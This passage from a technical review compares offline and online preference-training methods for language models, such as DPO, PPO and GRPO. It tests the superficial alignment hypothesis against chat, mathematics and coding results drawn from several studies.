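Each win rate averages two comparisons, one with the SFT model's answers and one with the preferred answers in the dataset. With correct labels, DP3O closed half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of iterative DPO, which is generous because it still trailed by 4.7 points. But about half of the online advantage in this experiment didn't require new answers.

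Online training can also do much worse than offline training. In the experiments with flipped labels, when almost half the labels were wrong, iterative DPO fell far below offline DPO because it kept writing new answers and choosing among them with a bad preference model. An offline method can therefore match or beat an online one simply because the reward is poor, and such a result would not be evidence for or against the superficial alignment hypothesis.

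Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with several offline methods. DPO, IPO and DP3O tied at 6.5 on MT-Bench, but their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 18.2%, 14.4% and 19.3% respectively.

### What parity on chat depends on

The main experiments differ in nearly everything that could affect the result:

| Study | Starting model | Source of the answers | Reward or labels | Budget | Judge |
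|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B after SFT | UltraFeedback only, no online arm | UltraFeedback labels | At least 24 settings per loss | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard |
| Tang and colleagues | T5 models, mostly 770M | Human preference datasets or the current model | 11B preference model, with a smaller copy for online training | Equal KL divergence | The 11B preference model |
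| Liu and colleagues | Llama3-8B-Instruct, Gemma2-27B-Instruct | Llama3-8B or Gemma2-9B, or the model itself every 32 steps | ArmoRM | About 10,000 pairs | AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | Five models from 1.5B to 8B | UltraFeedback or the model itself before each round | PairRM | One or two rounds | AlpacaEval 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B after SFT | Human preference dataset, or the model itself in three rounds | Reward model based on Mistral-7B | Same original data, unequal time | The same reward model |

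None of these studies measured how much of a win rate came from style. The nearest thing to a test is length control, which should shrink any online lead if the style explanation is right. On Gemma2-27B, the lead fell from 29.1 points to 9.9. But on Llama3-8B, it stayed at 6.9 points with DPO and rose from 6.2 to 9.5 with GRPO.

So length explains much of the online advantage on one model and none of it on the other. The remaining lead could still come from formatting, which length control doesn't adjust for. But style would then explain why online training won, while in the argument from the superficial alignment hypothesis it is supposed to explain why the two methods tie.

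Closeness between the data and the model has more direct support. It helped in Tang and colleagues' experiments, and it predicted which offline data worked with the humanline loss. But closeness isn't always enough to match online training. The offline answers for Llama3-8B-Instruct came from another copy of the same model, so they were about as close to the starting model as fixed data can be, and ordinary DPO still scored 6.9 points below online training. Closeness also isn't always desirable, since the weaker models that Sun and colleagues trained did better with answers from other sources.

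With well-chosen data, the choice of loss can determine whether offline training matches online training. The humanline result supports one part of the style argument, because a fixed set of about 10,000 pairs contained enough information to match online training on length-controlled chat scores. But ordinary DPO fell short with the same pairs. Syncing and clipping also made up for stale data on mathematics, where the reward depended mainly on correct answers, so their benefit isn't specific to learning a style.

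## Offline against online training when reasoning is tested as well as chat

Ordinary offline DPO usually trailed online training on chat, but the size of that gap means little without a comparison. Studies that also test the same methods on reasoning tasks provide one, and they are the best test of the superficial alignment hypothesis. If offline training does well on chat because performance there depends mostly on style, it should fall further behind online training on mathematics and code, where the right style isn't enough.

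A win rate and an accuracy aren't on the same scale, so it helps to ask what share of the online gain offline training achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{offline score} - \text{starting score}}{\text{online score} - \text{starting score}}$$

A share of 100% means that offline training matched online training, and a negative share means that it made the model worse. The hypothesis predicts a high share on chat and a lower one on reasoning. If the results don't fit this prediction, that would be a real problem for the hypothesis. If they do, they would be only modest evidence for it, because the coverage theory of Song and colleagues and the judging account of Swamy and colleagues predict much the same on hard problems.

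### Dialogue and competitive programming

In early 2024, DPO models did well on academic benchmarks, but the most successful products, such as ChatGPT, were trained with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*

The dialogue experiment used Llama 2 7B, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. A separate reward model, not used in training, gave the SFT model a score of 0.532, the DPO model 0.611 and the PPO model 0.718, so DPO achieved 42% of PPO's gain over SFT.

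The programming experiments used Code Llama 34B and two collections of contest problems, APPS and CodeContests. On APPS, the score is the share of problems that the model solves within five attempts. On CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem, and ten that pass the public tests are then run on the hidden tests.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
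|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| Offline DPO | not run | not run | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

A lack of fresh samples doesn't explain why the DPO model scored zero on code, even though the moderate gap on dialogue and the enormous one on code look like what the hypothesis predicts. That lack should have left the model near the 15.2% it started from. Instead, training damaged the model, and Xu and colleagues report that it produced many meaningless snippets. The training pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, written by other people, not by Code Llama.

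Iterative DPO's result on APPS is harder to explain by stale or mislabeled data. The model trained on programs it had written itself, with a solution from the dataset wherever all five of its attempts failed. These data were fresher than a fixed dataset, and the tests labeled them almost perfectly, but the model still ended below the SFT model. So some of the poor performance on code must come from how these runs used the DPO loss.

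PPO was also sensitive to its training settings on code. With a small batch and no advantage normalization, it cut the score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. The same basic version raised the dialogue reward to 0.706, almost as high as the final 0.718. If Xu and colleagues had tested only this version, they would have concluded that online training helps on dialogue and hurts on APPS. The contrast between the tasks therefore depends partly on how much each method was tuned.

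They also found a very large gap between DPO and PPO on a chat task. Starting from a Llama 2 7B model tuned on Alpaca's answers, they trained on SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons about safety and helpfulness. The share of safe answers was 41.6% at the start, 55.4% after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. Adding a round of SFT on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the share to 71.8%. Iterative DPO reached 99.9%, though its answers were much less helpful than PPO's. Most definitions of superficial alignment would count refusing harmful requests as superficial, yet DPO on mismatched data achieved only about a quarter of the gain from online PPO.

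### Gains by domain

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made a broader comparison with Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2. They trained it with DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets, using the same labeled pairs for both. (PPO used the pairs to train its reward model.) These are the averages over the five datasets:

| Domain | SFT model | After DPO | After PPO | PPO minus DPO |
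|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.5 | 49.8 | +1.3 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 | +2.9 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 87.6 | 89.8 | +2.3 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 62.4 | 59.9 | −2.5 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 49.1 | 49.2 | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.3 | −0.1 |

Online training led on reasoning and coding but not on instruction following, which again seems to fit the pattern. The fit is weaker than it looks, because the instruction-following score combines both versions of AlpacaEval with IFEval. PPO led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 alone, so it must have lost around three points or more on IFEval. AlpacaEval 2 measures what a chat judge prefers, and PPO's lead there was larger than on reasoning or coding.

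PPO's lead over DPO on reasoning also comes mostly from one dataset, Nectar, where it was 5.4 points. It averaged 0.3 points over the other four. In coding, DPO lowered the average score by 1.6 points and PPO raised it by 1.3, so more than half of the gap came from DPO's drop.

Even the gain in reasoning may come partly from how the models present their answers. Ivison and colleagues noticed that, when given no examples, the PPO models were far more likely than the offline-trained models to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems. They suggest that this explains the improvement. If so, online training helped by making a useful format more common, which is close to what the hypothesis says alignment does.

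In their best PPO run, the size of the online advantage depended heavily on when training stopped. Over three passes through the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, while IFEval peaked after half a pass and GSM8K after one. Stopping late would therefore give a large online advantage on chat and a smaller one on mathematics. Weakening the KL penalty had a similar effect, raising AlpacaEval 2 while lowering GSM8K.

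A better reward model improved mathematics more than chat. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised GSM8K from 53% to 58% but AlpacaEval 2 only from 26.1% to 26.7%. When PPO also trained on prompts from GSM8K's training set, the best model reached 62% on GSM8K, up from 46% before preference training. Offline DPO can't use such prompts unless someone first collects and labels answers to them.

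### The same loss on both tasks

Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues both compared offline DPO with online PPO, so the loss changed along with the switch from offline to online training. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the loss the same by running DPO offline, semi-online and online, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each time. That model wrote all the answers for the offline runs before training began. The data therefore started out on-policy in every run, and the runs differed mainly in whether the model wrote new answers as it trained.

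The math problems came from NuminaMath, a large collection with reference answers. A program checked the model's solutions, and each training pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect solution. Problems whose solutions were all correct or all wrong were skipped. The chat prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the answers, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair.

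The chat and reasoning results come from separately trained models. In the table, the AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, and GPT-4o is the judge for both chat benchmarks. NuminaMath here means a held-out set of problems from that collection, and AMC23 is a set of American math competition problems.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
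| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |
| Offline share of the online DPO gain | 56% | 44% | 55% | 24% | 46% |

Offline DPO achieved 56% of the online gain on MATH500, 46% on Arena-Hard and 24% on AlpacaEval 2, the reverse of the prediction. The online lead was also smallest on MATH500, at 5.0 points, compared with 12.2 on Arena-Hard and 23.4 on AlpacaEval 2. In log-odds, which account for a point meaning more near 0% or 100%, the leads were about 0.20, 0.50 and 0.95 respectively.

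Lanchantin and colleagues label their chat results inconsistently. One table labels the AlpacaEval 2 figures above as Arena-Hard scores from an older judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and the percentages in the paper's text use that label. Another table labels them as AlpacaEval 2 scores from GPT-4o. The second label is almost certainly right, because the figures have standard errors, which the paper reports for AlpacaEval, whereas it reports confidence intervals for Arena-Hard.

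On the same reading, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate judged by GPT-4 Turbo was 27.3% for the starting model, 53.2% after offline DPO and 83.1% after online DPO. Offline DPO therefore achieved 46% of the gain from online DPO, instead of 24%. On Arena-Hard it achieved 44%. Swapping the labels would change which benchmark each percentage belongs to, but none would exceed 46%.

Offline training achieved roughly half of the online gain on mathematics and somewhat less on chat. These results don't support the prediction that offline training comes closer to online training on chat. It is less certain that the opposite is true. If the published standard errors are treated as independent, the difference between 56% and 24% is a little under two standard errors, and the 44% on NuminaMath is no higher than most of the chat figures.

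Refreshing the answers occasionally worked nearly as well as refreshing them constantly, while never refreshing them led to much worse results. On mathematics, the model that received new answers every 100 updates scored 58.9% on MATH500, slightly above online DPO. On chat, refreshing every 5 or 10 updates also came close to online DPO on most measures, but training was unstable when the interval was 100.

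### How far the reversal can be trusted

Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for the chat runs but had more than 250,000 problems to draw on for mathematics. The chat runs made 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, so training went through every prompt about 48 times. The online model wrote new answers on each pass, while the offline model presumably saw the same 1,000 pairs each time. A larger set of chat pairs might have narrowed the gap between offline and online training.

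This caveat doesn't save the style argument, because a thousand examples, the number LIMA used, are supposed to be enough to teach a style. If 1,000 pairs from the model itself were too few, then the remaining improvement on chat was something a small fixed dataset doesn't teach.

The starting model also matters, because Meta had already put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through SFT and several rounds of preference training. It could already greet a user, lay out an answer and stop, so this experiment tests only the last part of the change from base model to assistant. Offline training may be enough for most of that change and fall short only in the last part, but the claim that offline training matches online training is mostly about that part.

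The model already solves 47% of the mathematics problems, so correct answers aren't rare, and most theories would predict only a modest advantage for online training. The result counts against a simple division between chat and reasoning, but it doesn't show what would happen on problems the model almost never solves.

The reward model also complicates the comparison, because it gave higher scores to long answers, and the online and semi-online models' answers grew longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues partly corrected for this by choosing checkpoints with a length-normalized reward, and AlpacaEval's length control also corrects for it. But the judge and the reward model may both score certain formatting higher, and online training had more opportunity to exploit this. If so, the gap between online and offline training on chat is largely a difference in style.

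Some evidence supports this reading. After online training on chat data from WildChat, the model's score fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on MATH500 and from 23.7% to 15.0% on AMC23, though part of the drop could be a failure to give the final answer in the required form. A model trained online on mathematics and then on chat scored higher on Arena-Hard than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a far larger model from the same family (61.2% against 56.4%), but much lower on MATH500 (33.3% against 67.2%).

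Other runs suggest that chat scores depend partly on skill. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained the chat-trained model further on mathematics, its MATH500 score rose to 54.7%, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 62.8% to 71.9%, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 50.4% to 62.3%. They think the chat scores rose because both chat benchmarks include mathematics and coding prompts. Training on both tasks at once gave 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2, so a model can improve on chat without losing mathematical accuracy.

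The mathematics comparison probably understates how well offline training can do, because the online runs regularly replaced the reference model with a newer copy and the offline run didn't. Liu and colleagues found with their humanline variant that such syncing can improve training on fixed data, so it may account for some of the five-point online lead on MATH500. It can't explain the online lead on chat, because the online chat runs left the reference model fixed.

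The kind of reward may explain why fresh samples helped more on chat than on mathematics. A solution to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, so once a fixed dataset includes a correct one, no later sample can earn a higher reward on that problem. Chat rewards have no such ceiling. After a few hundred updates, the trained model's average answer may be better than the best of the starting model's answers, and the old pairs then no longer show how to improve. Online training on mathematics also made the model's token choices much less varied, which left fewer contrasts to learn from in fresh samples. This happened less on chat. The explanation fits the results, but Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test it.

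### Rankings that change with size and grading

A study of mathematics alone shows how unstable such gaps can be. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K's training problems, using the same code and data pipeline for every method. The preference pairs came from the models themselves. At 1.5 billion parameters, the GSM8K scores were:

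| Method | Type | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 31.2% | not given |
| SGRPO, a form of GRPO | online | 58.0% | 26.6% |
| SFT | offline | 54.4% | 27.0% |
| IPO | offline | 52.2% | not given |
| KTO | offline | 51.2% | 26.6% |
| DPO | offline | 49.1% | 26.5% |
| SimPO | offline | 38.7% | 26.7% |

Online training scored 8.9 points higher than DPO. DPO achieved 67% of the gain from online training, and SFT on the dataset's worked solutions achieved 87%. At half a billion parameters, online training no longer led, scoring 32.5% compared with 34.0% for DPO.

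Results varied widely among the online methods. Two other variants of GRPO also sampled fresh answers but reached only 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes the score by about one point, much less than the choice between online and offline training. That may be fair for most of the 20 DPO variants in the study, none of which significantly beat the original DPO, but it isn't true of the online methods.

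On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the scores lie within 0.54 points of one another. All these models were trained only on GSM8K, so their MATH scores measure how well that training carried over, and the choice of method apparently made little difference. This doesn't show that the method is unimportant for hard mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on competition problems and found that online training scored higher on them. Li also reports a spread of only 0.47 points on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. These are multiple-choice tests of science questions and common sense, with no judge and no conversation, so the study has no chat result to compare with its mathematics results.

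At 7 billion parameters, the ranking of the offline methods reversed. SimPO, which had been last at the smaller size, came first with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9%. SFT came last with 76.4%, only 0.6 points above the starting model. Li ran no online method at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether online training keeps its lead at those sizes.

Much of that reversal comes from the way the answers were graded. Strict matching gives credit only for a correct number in the expected format, while flexible matching looks for the number elsewhere in the answer too. The two can differ enormously:

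| Model | Strict matching | Flexible matching |
|---|---|---|
| 3B starting model | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| 3B after SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% |
| 3B after DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| 3B after SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% |
| 7B after SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| 7B after DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| 7B after SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved about 63% of the problems under flexible matching but got credit for only 11% under strict matching. SFT raised its strict score by about seven points and lowered its flexible score by almost 19, even though both scores came from the same outputs. At 7 billion parameters, DPO ranks first under flexible matching and SimPO drops to fourth of the five offline methods.

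A mathematics benchmark can therefore measure format at least as much as a chat benchmark does. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, since offline training could do well on a reasoning benchmark just by teaching the model where to put the final number. Li reports flexible scores only for offline methods, so some of the 8.9-point online lead could also come from format.

### Offline successes on reasoning

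*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* shows that training on a fixed dataset can improve a model's performance on hard reasoning problems even after SFT, which is evidence against the claim that reasoning requires online training. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on Qwen2.5-32B with 666,000 reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1-0528. The resulting model scored 85.7% on AIME 2024 and 84.2% on AIME 2025. A round of offline reinforcement learning raised these scores to 90.9% and 85.6%.

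The fixed dataset took careful preparation:

1. They selected 6,068 difficult questions on which DeepSeek's solutions were long and not always correct.
2. Their own SFT model wrote eight answers to each question.
3. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compared the answers with the reference solutions and labeled them right or wrong.
4. They dropped questions where all eight answers were right or all were wrong, along with correct answers longer than 48,000 tokens.

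Training used the remaining 14,512 correct and 15,703 incorrect answers, making the tokens of correct answers more probable and those of incorrect answers less probable. The model's answers became much longer, from about 26,000 tokens to 40,000 on AIME 2025, and accuracy improved most on problems that needed long solutions.

The starting model wrote the data, and the filter kept only questions that model could sometimes solve. Under these conditions, a fixed dataset has plenty of useful contrasts. Lu and colleagues say that offline training is limited by the best examples in its dataset and suits models that are already strong. They ran no online training from the same checkpoint, so the result shows that offline training can help with hard mathematics, but not that it matches online training. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the gains are about one and a half problems in 2024 and less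 than half a problem in 2025.

Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs*, used answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, instead. Their starting model, DeepDistill-32B, had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. For each preference pair, they took DeepSeek-R1's best answer to a question and one that had failed verification, leaving out questions that it always or never got right. They trained with LD-DPO, a version of DPO that gives less weight to the extra tokens of the longer answer.

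| Test | Before | After DPO | After LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 75.8 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 65.7 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 64.2 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 59.7 | 74.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 78.9 | 86.4 | 89.0 |

Tian and colleagues report an average gain of 3.3 points for LD-DPO, but the average would be 1.6 without Arena-Hard, the benchmark with a chat judge. Arena-Hard showed by far the largest improvement, even though nearly three quarters of the training questions were about mathematics or code. This is the best support for the hypothesis among these studies, because training on a fixed dataset about reasoning increased the judge's preference for the answers far more than the number of problems the model solved. The answers on Arena-Hard also became 28% longer, which may have contributed to that preference.

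The study had no online arm either, so its claim that offline methods are comparable to online ones rests on results from other models. On IFEval, ordinary DPO lost 13 points while LD-DPO gained almost two, so offline methods should not all be treated alike.

### What predicts the gap

The labels "chat" and "reasoning" turn out to be poor guides to how well offline training does. The table collects the offline share of the online gain from the studies that ran both:

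| Study | Test | Main source of the offline answers | Offline share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Dialogue, reward score | existing dataset | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | Dialogue, safety | existing dataset | 24% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Instruction following | existing datasets | 98% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | starting model | 24% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | starting model | 46% |
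| Xu and colleagues | CodeContests | existing dataset | negative |
| Ivison and colleagues | Coding | existing datasets | negative |
| Ivison and colleagues | Reasoning | existing datasets | 34% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | MATH500 | starting model | 56% |
| Li | GSM8K, 1.5B model | starting model | 67% |

On chat, offline training achieved between 24% and 98% of the gain from online training. On mathematics and code, the share seems to depend on who wrote the answers in the training data. Offline DPO achieved at least 44% of the online gain when the starting model had written them (the lowest share was on NuminaMath), and at most 34% when they came from elsewhere. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the studies also differ in model, loss and difficulty, and Ivison and colleagues' percentages are calculated from small gains. But it agrees with Xu and colleagues' results on safety,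 where bringing the model closer to the dataset helped a great deal.

Who writes the training answers depends on how often the starting model succeeds. On CodeContests, the SFT model solved only 0.9% of problems within ten attempts. A fixed dataset of its own programs would have contained hardly any correct ones, so outside solutions were the obvious alternative. The model that Lanchantin and colleagues used initially solved between 24% and 47% of the problems in their three mathematics tests, and Li's 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 31% of GSM8K, so both could generate useful training pairs themselves. Offline training is therefore weakest on tasks that the model rarely gets right, because its own answers offer few contrasts between correct and incorrect, and other people's answers may be too unlike what it would write.

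The comparison also depends on how much room there is to improve on the answers in the fixed dataset. There is little room on a mathematics problem if the dataset already contains a correct solution, because that solution earns the full reward. There is more in open-ended chat, where a reward model can keep assigning higher scores to new answers. This favors online training on chat, where the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts it is least necessary, although higher scores help only if the reward model is good.

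A gap on reasoning also appears mainly when the test resembles the training problems. The methods Li compared differed by 19 points on GSM8K and by almost nothing on MATH. Chat models could easily tie on a mathematics test they weren't trained for, and this would be very little evidence about whether online training can teach mathematics.
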